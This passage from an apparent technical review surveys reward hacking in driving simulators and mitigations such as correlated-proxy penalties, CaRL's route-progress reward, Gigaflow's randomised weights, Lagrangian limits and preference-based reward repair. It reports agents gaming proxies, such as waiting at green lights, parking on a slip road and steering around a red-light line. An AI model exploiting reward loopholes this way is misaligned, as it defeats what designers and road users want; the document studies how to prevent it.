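Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy by imagining typical behaviour and picking a measure that correlates with the goal in that setting. They therefore define a proxy relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. The proxy must have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

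This definition excludes rewards that were never reasonable. If a designer flipped the sign of the true reward, training would produce terrible driving, but nobody would say that the agent had hacked a proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that the definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The definition also sets a clear threshold for failure.

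Suppose human drivers behind the van wait 40% of the time, pull out 59% of the time and squeeze past 1% of the time. For these drivers, the correlation between proxy and true value is 0.96, and the average true value is 0.66. An agent that always squeezes past gets a true value of 0.40, below the drivers' average, so its behavior counts as reward hacking despite the high correlation.

Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a limit on how badly such a policy can do. If both improvements are in standard deviations under the base policy, then

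> true improvement ≥ (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) ÷ r

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. It grows quickly when the agent often does something that the base policy rarely does.

| New policy | χ² | Proxy improvement | Guaranteed true improvement | Actual true improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull out | 0.69 | 0.80 | at least 0.60 | 0.83 |
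| Always squeeze past | 99 | 1.80 | at least −0.88 | −0.87 |

The formula guarantees an improvement if the policy pulls out more often than people do, since that is a small departure from their behaviour, but not if it squeezes past 100 times as often as they do, which is a huge one. This suggests subtracting a penalty based on χ² from the proxy during training. At the strength given by the formula, the best policy in the van example pulls out about 95% of the time and squeezes past the other 5%, so the penalty limits the bad manoeuvre but doesn't eliminate it.

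They tested this on the traffic simulation with the merging car, using a standard model of human driving as the base policy. True reward is negative here, so values closer to zero are better:

| Training | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Base policy, no training | −2.28 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 |
| Proxy with a penalty on changed action probabilities | −1.29 |
| Proxy with a penalty on changed situations and actions | −1.15 |
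| True reward | −0.93 |

Training on the proxy alone made traffic about 25 times worse by this measure than it was under the base policy, while training with either penalty made it better. The penalty that compares whole situations has a stronger theoretical basis. A tiny change in steering at each moment barely changes the action probabilities, but after a few seconds it can put the car in a different lane. In two of the other simulations, penalising only the change in action probabilities did not improve on the base policy.

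These are the best results for each method, and Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by checking the true reward. A designer who could check the true reward for a real car would have less need of a proxy.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) raises the same objection. Its method trains the agent to do as well as it can under the worst possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy. The resulting formula resembles the earlier one but gives a tighter guarantee. For the van, the guaranteed improvement from always pulling out rises from 0.60 to 0.70 standard deviations.

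Their agents had better worst-case returns than those trained with the earlier method. In the traffic simulation, they also had higher and steadier average returns across 1,000 sampled reward functions at each of many values of r. But the designer still has to supply r, and there is no established way to do so. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic. This method doesn't use the true reward, but it also doesn't measure how well the proxy tracks the true reward.

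Driving suits these methods in one respect, because plenty of recordings of human drivers can serve as a base policy. But the guarantee covers only policies limited to actions the base policy sometimes takes. If the recorded drivers never squeezed past a van, the correlation over the remaining two options would be 1, but the formula would not apply to policies that squeeze past.

Liu and colleagues found that agents trained with the earlier method still sometimes did things outside the base policy's range, partly because the network that estimates departure from that policy hadn't trained for long enough. They left these runs out of their worst-case scores and reported their frequency separately, since the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad, but for a car those runs matter most. Rare events in the recordings cause a similar problem, because human drivers crash so seldom that a proxy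 can badly misjudge crashes and still correlate highly with the true reward.

### Misspecification or Goodhart?

The wider term for these failures, specification gaming, covers any behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving what people wanted. The definition that Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give in *Specification gaming* doesn't require the proxy ever to have worked. Karwowski and colleagues use "Goodharting" more narrowly, for cases where optimising the proxy helps at first and then does harm. By that standard, the failures of driving agents divide roughly as follows:

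| Failure | Did the proxy track the goal at first? | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Car parks on the slip road to raise average speed | Yes, smaller networks merged normally | Extremal Goodhart |
| Teams stop their agents early on the CARLA leaderboard | Yes, on short routes | Adversarial Goodhart |
| Agent drives round a red light | Unknown | Possibly extremal Goodhart |
| Lane score prefers a slow drive to a sensible pass | Not in that scene | Misspecification |
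| Crash halfway scores more than staying parked | Not for that choice | Misspecification |
| Agent ignores stop signs | No, the reward had no such term | Misspecification |

A designer can find many misspecifications before any training by comparing the returns of a few drives by hand. Goodhart effects are harder to find this way because the designer has to think of the strange behaviour first. The two problems also need different fixes. Stopping training sooner would have kept the merging car on the road, but it wouldn't teach an agent to stop at signs that its reward leaves out.

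Knox and colleagues would narrow the term further, because they don't count trading one part of the true objective for another as Goodharting. The same reasoning suggests that an agent with a low crash penalty, which takes more risks to arrive sooner, is trading one real goal for another but gives them the wrong weights. The agent that squeezes past the van is different because it gains its extra 0.2 points by avoiding the lane penalty, which is only reward shaping.

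A wrong weight can be a plain mistake in the formula and also cause a Goodhart effect during training. In Karwowski and colleagues' geometry, a wrong weight turns the reward direction away from the true one just as a missing term does, so it can also make the true reward rise and then fall. An untrained agent crashes constantly, and even a small penalty will make it crash less early in training. A more capable agent might then learn which risks increase its reward. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, larger networks lowered the true reward in one of the four cases with wrong weights.

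Designers can tell whether a particular case is a Goodhart effect by measuring the true outcome, or something close to it, at several stages of training. For the red light in Tartu, this would mean counting how often earlier versions of the agent went round the line. If earlier versions mostly stopped and later ones didn't, the loophole would be a Goodhart effect. If earlier versions ran the light just as often in some other way, the proxy may never have taught the agent to stop.

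### Are proxies still worth using?

Maximising a proxy need not end badly. *The reverse Goodhart problem* points out that for some pairs of proxy and true value, strong optimisation of the proxy makes the true value rise even faster. Driving has at least a mild example of an unrewarded benefit, since the Tartu agent learned to change lanes before turning although its reward had no term for this.

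In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth accepts that proxies help people make decisions when the true values are too complicated to measure. Nobody can write down everything that passengers, cyclists and other drivers want from a car, so a driving agent has to train on a simpler proxy.

Neth builds on a 2020 theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. It applies when a proxy leaves out some of the things people value and everything they value competes for the same limited resources. Maximising the proxy then eventually pushes each thing it leaves out to its lowest possible level. Neth adds that the result is worse than doing nothing if at least one of these neglected things is currently above its lowest level and letting it fall that far would be so bad that no gain elsewhere could make up for it.

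Passenger comfort could meet these conditions. Braking later and harder saves time, so an agent whose reward omits comfort gains by braking as hard as it can. How bad this gets depends on the minimum comfort the simulator allows. If it limits the car to gentle braking, comfort can't fall very far. Some other omitted features, such as signalling, don't compete with anything in the reward. Using the indicator takes no time, so an agent whose reward omits it has no reason to avoid signalling or to signal correctly. The theorem also describes only the long run, so a designer can't use it to work out how much training is safe.

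Neth measures the harm in two ways. The first compares the agent's choice with the best option, and by that measure squeezing past the van loses 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Learning the true values and using them instead of the proxy would therefore be worth at most 0.5. The second compares the choice with the status quo, so the result depends on who was driving before. If the agent replaces the human drivers, who averaged 0.66, the true value falls by 0.26. If it replaces an older agent that always waited behind the van, the true value rises from 0.3 to 0.4, an improvement despite the flawed proxy.

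Neth finds it most plausible to optimise the best available proxy, stop if things start to get worse, and then look for a better one. The designer only has to know whether the true value is rising or falling, which requires much less than measuring it in full. A few days of driving might be enough to tell whether jerky braking or blocked junctions are becoming more common, but doing the same for fatal crashes could take years, even with a large fleet.

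## Do simpler rewards or hard limits close the loopholes?

Two simulator projects published in 2025 provide the best evidence that designers can avoid many of these failures. CaRL trains its agent on a much simpler reward. Gigaflow, built at Apple, keeps a long list of reward terms but trains on far more driving. A third approach, constrained reinforcement learning, removes the most important rules from the reward sum and makes them limits.

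### Waiting at green lights

Roach, a driving agent from 2021, uses a type of reward that later became common. Handwritten rules calculate the speed, position and heading the car should have at each moment, and the agent earns more reward the closer the car comes to them. This gives the agent constant feedback, which makes learning easier.

*CaRL* trained agents on this reward in the CARLA simulator, and some of them learned to wait at green lights. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward there. CARLA's lights often have long red phases and short green ones. An agent that waited through a green light lost a little reward, then collected much more during the next red.

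Suppose a light is red for 50 seconds and green for 10, and a car earns one point for each second at the desired speed, which is zero when the light is red. A car that never moves earns 50 of the 60 points per cycle. To score higher by driving, it would have to match the desired speed more than 83% of the time without crashing, which is hard for an agent that is still learning to steer.

In many training runs, the agents eventually lost the habit. Even then, the fully trained agents approached green lights more slowly than usual, presumably because this made them more likely to catch the next red.

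### A reward with a fixed total

CaRL replaces all this with progress along the route:

> reward = percentage of the route just completed × soft penalty factors − terminal penalty

The soft factors are normally 1 and fall below 1 while the car breaks a lesser rule, such as the speed limit. A serious infraction ends the drive, so the car can't earn anything more. Collisions and red-light violations also subtract a terminal penalty of one point. Suppose the car completes 60% of a route properly, covers another 10% while speeding, with a factor of 0.5 (an invented value), and then hits another car. Its return is 60 + (10 × 0.5) − 1 = 64.

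A route has only 100 points, and the agent can collect each one once, so it earns nothing by waiting at a light or driving in circles. The formula also leaves the agent to work out the right speed and position, which follows the textbook advice to reward results rather than methods.

The drawback is that the agent gets fewer hints, and at first it learned less. The team compared the two rewards at two batch sizes, a batch being the amount of experience that the algorithm averages over before each adjustment to the network. These are CARLA driving scores out of 100, averaged over five training runs:

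| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With the larger batch, the agents trained on Roach's reward stood still on many routes, collecting the rewards for position and heading but not the one for speed. The team hypothesizes that averaging over more experience removes some of the randomness that would otherwise lead an agent to abandon a bad habit. CaRL's reward avoids this problem because it gives agents nothing for standing still.

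Large batches let developers spread training over many processors. With batches of 16,384 and 300 million samples of driving, CaRL scored 64, up from 31 for a similar setup with 10 million samples. The best earlier agent trained by reinforcement learning, Roach with its original settings, scored 22.

The score rose from 22 to 64 with a new reward, better training settings and 30 times as much data. When each reward is used with its better batch size, the scores are 38 and 34, and individual runs varied enough that this gap could be chance. The evidence that CaRL's reward keeps working as training grows is much stronger than the evidence that it produces better driving at a small scale.

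A rule-based program, PDM-Lite, still scored 73 on the same routes. It has an unfair advantage because it receives advance information about which staged hazard is coming and has special rules for some hazards.

### What the simple reward leaves open

CaRL aims for the drive with the highest return to also have the highest benchmark score. This is sensible, but the agent inherits the benchmark's flaws. For example, when another car rear-ends the agent, CARLA counts it as the agent's fault, and such crashes are one of CaRL's two main kinds of failure. nuPlan ignores red-light violations, so a car could run every red light and still get a perfect score if it hit nobody.

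CaRL's reward and CARLA's driving score also agree only for perfect drives. Suppose an agent has completed 70% of a route and will certainly hit a car at 85% if it continues. Without discounting, CaRL's reward gives it 70 points for stopping and 84 for driving into the crash. Under the 2.0 version of CARLA's driving score, finishing the route with that one collision gives 60, so stopping is better. CaRL's reward removes the incentive to stop early, but only by making this crash score higher than stopping.

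By the same arithmetic, a crash halfway along the route earns 49 points and staying parked earns zero, so CaRL would fail the first test in Knox and colleagues' audit, as seven of the nine older rewards did. The terminal penalty is deliberately small because a large one would teach a policy early in training to stay parked. Most of the points lost in a crash are those for the rest of the route, so the loss shrinks as the car gets closer to its destination. A crash after 10% of the route loses 91 points, while one after 95% loses six.

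An agent can usually avoid the crash and still collect the remaining points, so driving carefully usually earns it more. CaRL hit other vehicles about one-seventh as often as Roach, but twice as often as PDM-Lite.

The reward didn't stay quite so simple on nuPlan either. Simulations there always last 15 seconds, and a car that finished its route early would have no reason to avoid crashing afterwards, so the team added a small bonus for every moment the car survives. A parked car also receives this bonus, but the fixed length limits the total.

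### Gigaflow's randomised rewards

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, who built Gigaflow, did nearly the opposite. Their reward is a weighted sum with terms for goals, collisions, comfort, lane position, reversing and several other things. They gave each simulated driver random weights instead of searching for the right ones. This method is called reward conditioning, and the Tartu study later copied it. After training, a designer can choose a driving style by setting the weights, without retraining.

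| Behaviour | Range in training | Setting for the long test |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or goal | +1 | +1 |
| Hitting a vehicle or pedestrian | 0 to −3, and −0.1 for each m/s | −3, and −0.1 for each m/s |
| Leaving the road | 0 to −3 | −3 |
| Crossing a stop line on red | 0 to −1 | −1 |
| Exceeding a comfort limit, at each step | 0 to −0.1 | −0.05 |

The variety also makes the traffic harder to predict. A driver can't see the other drivers' weights, so it has to cope with cautious cars, cars that run lights and a few that drive against traffic. The team also occasionally hid other vehicles from up to 5% of drivers and made up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

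With these settings, a crash at 10 metres per second loses only as much reward as four goals add. That penalty is very low by the audit's standard, yet the agent averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). It also beat the best specialised planners on three benchmarks that score driving differently. For example, running a red light loses almost as much as hitting a vehicle in CARLA, but can raise the score in nuPlan. An agent that had only found one benchmark's loopholes would probably not have done well on all three.

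The 3-million-kilometre figure, however, comes from a test under simplified conditions. All 50 cars on the map ran the same policy with cautious settings. The team removed the random variation in how cars respond to their controls, used ordinary traffic-light timing, and made each car behave as if it were 10 centimetres larger on each side. The test shows that cautious copies of one policy can drive very long distances together without crashing, but it doesn't measure how often the agent would crash among people.

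### Why Gigaflow rarely ran red lights

The Tartu agent, which learned to drive round red lights, trained on a reward modelled on Gigaflow's. On three sets of CARLA routes, Sisask et al. list red-light violation rates of 2.20, 3.66 and 2.82 for the Tartu network whose violations they inspected, compared with 0.01, 0.00 and 0.04 for Gigaflow. Most of the Tartu violations came from a mismatch between two definitions of running a light, but the difference is still very large.

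Gigaflow's designers considered why an agent might run a red light. One reason is discounting, which shrinks every reward that a wait delays. Gigaflow multiplies future rewards by 0.999 for each 0.3-second step. If the rewards ahead of a waiting car are worth three points, a 10-second wait loses about 0.1 points, far less than the one-point penalty for running the light. A wait of more than about two minutes would lose over a point, so the best policy would be to run the light.

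They therefore kept every red light in training to 10 seconds or less. With a substantial red-light penalty, running such a short light was never worthwhile, so the agent never learned to do it. According to the team, the agent also waited at much longer lights in the benchmarks. The formula still contains the incentive to run long lights, but the fix works because the agent never encountered that incentive in training.

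But short red lights can't explain the difference between Gigaflow's agent and the Tartu agent, because red lights in Tartu also lasted 10 seconds at most. Gigaflow's agent had ten times as many parameters and trained on 9,500 years of driving, compared with 57 years for the Tartu agent. It also trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, while the Tartu agent trained only on a map of Tartu. Any of these differences could matter, and Sisask et al. did not test them separately.

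Gigaflow's team also put a lot of work into the simulator. Once the agent rarely crashed, programming errors caused many of the remaining incidents. For example, the simulator counted some cars as leaving the road because its map had gaps less than a millimetre wide between lanes. Neither the reward formula nor more training would have closed these gaps. The team repeatedly trained agents, watched recordings of the incidents, and fixed the errors they found. A simple reward formula can therefore depend on a lot of work on how the simulator measures each term.

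*CaRL* questions whether the random weights are worth the extra training. Its largest version scored 93.1 on nuPlan with reactive traffic, compared with Gigaflow's 93.8, and trained on a thousandth as many samples. But Gigaflow's simulator is so much faster that the two needed similar amounts of computing.

### Self-play agents in unfamiliar traffic

A benchmark from May 2026 tests whether self-play agents can drive among cars that don't behave like them. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained an agent with rewards only for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They then placed it in traffic controlled by different kinds of driver, starting from situations in Waymo's recordings. A drive scores zero if the agent causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal, and otherwise gets a score for comfort and lane position:

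| Other drivers | 1,000 difficult scenes | 1,000 random scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play agents of the same kind | 59.5 | 64.0 |
| A simple rule-based driver model | 46.7 | 58.8 |
| A network that imitates people | 48.5 | 56.5 |
| Recorded human drivers | 38.8 | 53.1 |

The recorded drivers are unusually hard to drive among because they can't react to the agent. The rule-based cars do react, but the agent still caused far more collisions with them than with copies of itself. In the difficult scenes, its collision rate was near zero among copies of itself and about ten times higher in rule-based traffic. More training did not steadily reduce that higher rate, even after 100 billion steps.

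A second agent, trained with extra reward terms for comfort and lane keeping, had an even larger gap. Making the reward simpler or more detailed did not solve the problem, because the agent had adapted to its training partners. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes the habits that such agents develop as effective but "alien". It calls the usual remedies, reward engineering and randomisation, brittle and labour-intensive.

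These results don't refute Gigaflow, because the agents in the table had fixed rewards and a tenth of Gigaflow's training steps. Distelzweig and colleagues credit reward conditioning with producing robust policies. In Gigaflow's own Waymo-based test, its agent was rarely at fault when it drove among rule-based cars. The comparison suggests that variety among training partners matters and that a large amount of self-play can't replace it.

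With reward conditioning, the designer still has to choose the range of weights for training and then the setting for the finished car. The most cautious setting may not be the safest. When Distelzweig and colleagues tested three conditioned drivers in rule-based traffic, the "cautious" one crashed slightly more often than the "normal" one, perhaps because it hesitated where other cars drove as if it would move.

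They also combined self-play with handwritten rules. A rule-based planner drives by default and hands over to the self-play agent only when all 15 of its plans would crash, leave the road or make no progress. In the difficult scenes, the combination did better than the self-play agent on its own in seven of eight kinds of traffic. The benchmark has no traffic lights or stop signs, so it can't test whether an agent obeys them.

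### How a limit becomes a penalty

CaRL and Gigaflow both leave crashes and red lights inside the reward, where an agent can trade them for progress. Constrained reinforcement learning instead asks for the best policy among those that keep each kind of violation rare enough:

> maximise the average reward, subject to: violation rate ≤ limit, for each rule

With a hard limit, the designer sets how often the agent may run a red light, such as on 1% of drives, and doesn't have to decide how many kilometres of progress would offset running one.

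Most training algorithms can only maximise a single number, so researchers usually turn the limits back into penalties. Each rule gets a weight called a Lagrange multiplier, written λ:

> training objective = average reward − λ × (violation rate − limit), with one such term per rule

The difference from an ordinary penalty is that λ changes during training:

> new λ = old λ + step size × (violation rate − limit), but never below zero

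Take a limit of 1% and a step size of 20. The violation rates below are invented:

| Round of training | Drives with a red-light violation | λ before | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4% | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 1% | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 3.6 | 3.5 |

The penalty λ rises while the agent runs more red lights than the limit allows and falls while it runs fewer. If training settles, λ ends up roughly as large as it needs to be to hold violations at the limit. The running example instead fixes the penalty at five points, which may be far too high or too low, and a designer would find that out only after training.

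A falling penalty also encourages the agent to break the rules as often as the limit allows. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reach a goal in a small grid world without stepping on lava or running its battery low. They limited each type of violation to 1%, and both rates rose towards that limit during training. A 1% limit on red-light violations therefore also allows an agent to run red lights on 1% of drives if that saves time.

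### Limits compared with fixed weights

Girgis and colleagues then used NAVSIM to test limits. They took a vision-language model trained to imitate human driving and trained it further with a method that proposes several plans for each scene and reinforces those that do better than the group. They set limits on three of the rules in EPDMS, the benchmark's extended score. At least 99% of plans had to avoid at-fault collisions, stay within the drivable area and drive in the correct direction. Within those limits, the model maximised the averaged part of the score, which includes progress and comfort.

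Girgis and colleagues found that the order of the arithmetic mattered. The training method divides scores by how much they vary within a group of plans. Suppose progress and collisions have equal weights, but progress varies three times as much between plans. If the algorithm adds the two before dividing, progress counts three times as much as collisions despite the equal weights. Girgis and colleagues instead divide each part by its own variation before applying the weights, so raising a rule's multiplier strengthens that rule as intended.

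The table gives results on the benchmark's difficult test scenes. All figures are out of 100. The middle four columns come from the first stage, which uses real scenes, and the second stage tests recovery.

| Training | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Driving direction | Progress | EPDMS, stage 1 | EPDMS, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 95.3 | 78.9 | 97.8 | 83.6 | 65.1 | 44.4 |
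| EPDMS as the reward | 89.7 | 80.0 | 94.7 | 94.4 | 61.2 | 38.1 |
| Equal fixed weights | 90.8 | 66.1 | 90.0 | 95.4 | 49.0 | 37.0 |
| Hand-tuned fixed weights | 93.2 | 76.5 | 97.1 | 89.0 | 62.3 | 38.5 |
| Limits, Girgis and colleagues' method | 95.7 | 92.8 | 98.9 | 79.6 | 77.4 | 51.6 |
| Limits, an older method (PPO-Lagrangian) | 98.6 | 89.1 | 99.4 | 72.1 | 73.7 | 53.6 |

With fixed weights, further training left the planner worse than imitation alone had. It covered more ground but more often left the drivable area and hit things. The hand-tuned version put 80% of the weight on the drivable area, where the imitation model was weakest, and still scored below that model. Unlike fixed weights, the multipliers could adjust as problems appeared during training. The drivable-area score improved within about 1,000 training steps, and when collisions became more common later, the collision multiplier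 rose sharply.

Training the agent directly on EPDMS also lowered its EPDMS, which is surprising because the test uses the same score. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the multiplication in EPDMS, which makes the whole score zero if there is any serious violation. A plan that barely clips the kerb therefore scores the same as one that drives into a wall, so the agent gets no signal about which is closer to being acceptable.

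CaRL also multiplies its reward terms, and its agents learned well. One likely reason is that a CaRL agent keeps the reward for progress it made before a crash, whereas a NAVSIM plan that crashes in its fourth second scores zero. The experiments also differ in the simulator, the network and the amount of training, so comparing them doesn't show which difference caused the result.

The limits clearly beat the fixed weights here, but the planner that scored best in the first stage missed all three 99% targets on the test scenes. It left the drivable area in about 7% of them and made less progress than the imitation model. The older method of applying limits did better in the second stage but made even less progress, so the advantage comes more from using limits than from the new way of applying them. PDM-Closed, the benchmark's rule-based reference planner, scored higher than every planner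 in the table, with 83.4 in the first stage and 68.7 in the second.

### What a limit still needs

A limit applies only to what the simulator counts as a violation, so the Tartu agent that steered around the red line would satisfy a limit of zero violations. A strict limit would even make the detour more attractive by ruling out crossing the line. CaRL's rule of ending the drive has the same weakness, although its definition of running a light would catch this detour. Girgis and colleagues set no limit on traffic-light violations because their planner hardly ever committed any in early tests. That choice was reasonable for this planner, but it depended on those tests.

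The designer also has to choose the limit. NAVSIM plans last four seconds, so a 99% target allows one at-fault collision every 400 seconds, or less than seven minutes of driving. To match the American average of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres, a car travelling at 36 km/h could crash in only one plan out of 20 million. The team had about 11,000 scenes for this stage of training, so a competent agent's measured crash rate would nearly always be zero, and the algorithm couldn't use it to adjust the multiplier. A simulator as fast as Gigaflow could measure such rare events, though only in simulated traffic.

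A limit on an average can also hide where the violations happen. If one scene in 200 contains a cyclist at a junction, an agent could hit the cyclist every time and still meet a limit that allows collisions in 1% of scenes. A separate limit for cyclists would prevent this, but the designer would have to think of cyclists at junctions and every other rare situation that needs its own limit.

The multipliers work only during training, so the finished network still needs a separate check to stop it from breaking rules on the road. Examples include Waymo's onboard layer and the safe distances in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

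Sometimes no plan satisfies every limit. Suppose a van blocks a narrow street, and the car must not cross the solid line, must leave a metre beside parked vehicles, and must not hold up traffic for more than two minutes. If such scenes are common enough, the agent can't keep all three violation rates within their limits, and the multipliers keep rising. Girgis and colleagues scale their weights to add up to one, so the rules compete for weight as the weight on progress shrinks. The rule furthest over its limit gains weight fastest, so the result depends on how strict each limit is and how the designer measures each violation. A designer who wants the car to cross the line before it squeezes past the van has to specify that order, for instance with a ranking like the one in a rulebook.

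## Can the reward be learned from people instead?

People can often recognise good driving even when they can't write a formula for it. Researchers have therefore tried to learn rewards from recordings of human drivers and from people's judgements about which of two drives is better. They have also tried to work out what a designer meant by a flawed formula.

### Inferring a reward from human driving

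Inverse reinforcement learning starts with recordings of human driving and looks for a reward function that would explain them. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) traces the idea in driving to a 2004 method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, which was later used to learn different driving styles in a highway simulation. The reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, as in the running example, but the weights are unknown. The algorithm starts with trial weights, trains an agent on them, and compares the agent's driving with the human's. If the agent spends 40 seconds out of lane where the human spent five, the lane penalty is probably too small, so the algorithm raises it and trains again.

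The main difficulty is that many rewards explain the same behaviour, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes. In the running example, waiting one minute at a red light loses 0.6 points of progress, so a driver would always wait whether the penalty for running the light was 0.7 points or 7,000. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because it makes every drive equally good.

Recordings also include bad habits. If drivers usually do 55 km/h in a 50 zone and roll through stop signs on empty roads, the inferred reward will treat both as acceptable. Some people may want a car to drive that way, but the algorithm can't distinguish a sensible exception from carelessness. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes a method that learns from drives of varying quality by ranking them, which requires a way to judge which drives are better.

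### Learning from pairs of drives

Preference learning collects such judgements directly. A person watches two drives, A and B, and picks the better one. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that people pick the better drive more reliably when the difference is larger:

> probability of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(return of A − return of B))

If the returns are equal, the probability that a person prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's return is one point higher, and to 90% if A's return is 2.2 points higher. Training infers the returns from people's choices. If 73% of people prefer a wide pass around a cyclist to a close one, the algorithm adjusts a neural network until it scores the wide pass about one point higher.

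Learning a reward from people's choices works best when people sometimes disagree. Suppose 1,000 people all prefer a drive without a crash to one with a crash. Any reward difference between the two drives above about seven points fits those answers well, so researchers can't tell from them whether a crash should cancel ten kilometres of progress or 75,000. To find out, they would have to ask about small risks, such as whether saving ten seconds is worth a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, but people can't see that risk in a video.

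The model also treats disagreement between raters as a sign that two drives are close in quality. If half the raters strongly prefer brisk merging and the other half strongly prefer gentle merging, the network learns to score the two equally, even though none of the raters thinks they are equally good.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design in 2017. It assumes that a designer chose a reward because it led to good driving in the situations the designer had in mind. The algorithm considers several possible true rewards and gives more probability to those that would have made the written reward a sensible choice. In unfamiliar situations, the agent can then avoid actions that would be bad under some of the likely rewards.

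The red light in Tartu shows how this could help. The written reward subtracts one point for touching the red line. A designer who had pictured only cars that stay in their lane could have meant either "don't touch the line" or "don't enter the junction on red". Under the first meaning, driving round the line at a ten-second light scores about 0.25 points more than waiting, but under the second it scores 0.75 points less. If the two meanings are equally likely, the detour scores 0.25 points less than waiting on average, so the agent should wait.

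But someone has to include the second meaning among the possibilities. An agent that avoids anything bad under any plausible meaning may also become too cautious to drive. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* adds that the method assumes the written reward already produces nearly the best behaviour, which was not true of the faulty rewards in the paper's experiments.

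### Repairing a written reward

That paper's own method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the written reward and learns a correction from preferences:

> repaired reward = written reward + learned correction

The algorithm trains an agent on the written reward, then pairs the agent's drives with drives from a reference policy, such as a rough imitation of human driving. A person picks the better drive in each pair, the algorithm updates the correction, and the process repeats.

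The algorithm is designed to change the written reward only where it ranks a pair of drives wrongly, preferably by lowering the score of the worse drive rather than raising the score of the better one. In the earlier merging example, parking on the slip road gave an average speed of 26.1 m/s, and merging gave 25. A person would prefer the merge, so the correction would push the score for parking below 25. This suits reward hacking, where the written reward has usually given some bad behaviour too high a score.

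One test used the same kind of traffic simulation, with a fleet of automated cars joining a highway. Each round compared 19 drives from the agent with 19 from the reference policy, giving 361 pairs. Repair produced better driving than the reference policy and steadier results than other methods. In traffic, it did not have a statistically significant lead over every alternative, and learning a reward from scratch did about as well. It did have such a lead at some stage in each of the other three tasks.

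A program made these comparisons instead of people, because thousands of expert judgements would have cost too much. It generated the preferences from the true reward using the Bradley–Terry formula. Real raters may make mistakes that this formula doesn't describe.

The traffic agent also kept its performance when it trained on the repaired reward for longer than usual, but in the insulin task, longer training eventually made the results worse. The paper therefore recommends training the final agent for as many steps as the agents trained during repair. Knox and colleagues suspected that handwritten rewards have the same problem.

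### A learned judge for driving

In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to score driving paths. The model takes a front camera image, the car's speed and acceleration, a navigation instruction and a proposed path, and writes an explanation and a set of scores. Unlike a rule-based reward, it doesn't need exact positions for other cars and the road edge, so developers could use it on recordings without detailed labels.

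However, its training scores came from automated checks, not human raters. NAVSIM's simulator supplied the scores for collisions, drivable area, progress, time to collision and comfort. A simple rule checked whether the path followed the instruction, and a larger vision-language model assessed whether the path was legal.

Chen and colleagues used the model's predicted PDM score to train a planner, then tested the planner on Bench2Drive, a benchmark built on CARLA. They compared this with training on the PDM score that the rules compute:

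| Training | Driving score | Routes completed successfully | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| Predicted PDM score | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Rule-computed PDM score | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Rule-computed score plus learned scores for instructions and legality | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

The predicted score gave about three-quarters of the improvement that the rule-computed score did, a good result for a model that had never trained on CARLA images. But comfort fell by more than half, and it fell further under the rewards that produced higher driving scores. The PDM score includes comfort, but nearly every path in the training data passes the comfort test, so the score may have given the planner little reason to drive smoothly. The handwritten reward lowered comfort even more, so learning the reward was not the main cause of the drop.

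The model was less useful for choosing between paths. When another planner proposed four paths per scene, picking the one with the best true PDM score raised the average from 90.3 to 93.0, but picking the one DriveReward rated highest raised it only to 90.5. DriveReward's choices made more progress than the planner's usual paths but scored slightly lower on collisions, drivable area and time to collision. One possible reason is that the model was right about collisions in only 80.6% of its test cases, so it may have rated some dangerous paths highest.

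### Does a learned reward escape Goodhart's law?

A learned reward is still a proxy, and an agent can exploit its errors. The reward-repair paper gives an example from a game in which a robot waters tomatoes. One method it tested learned a reward from scratch using 1,800 preferences, which consistently favoured runs that visited more tomatoes. The learned reward therefore gave points for every visit, so the robot stayed at one tomato to collect them repeatedly. A car that drives in circles to collect rewards for progress exploits the same kind of error.

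The clearest measurements come from simulated robots. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) studied a planner that generates 256 variations on a plan, scores them with a reward learned from preferences, and combines them, giving more weight to those with higher scores. A harder search puts more of the weight on the top few plans.

In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips without knowing which had the higher true reward, and chose correctly in 97.6% of the pairs that weren't too close to call. The arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs with the gentlest search, but in none of the 20 with a much harder search. The planner started from a policy learned by imitation, which opened the drawer every time without any search. Searching improved the planner's performance when it used the true reward, so the problem was the learned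 reward.

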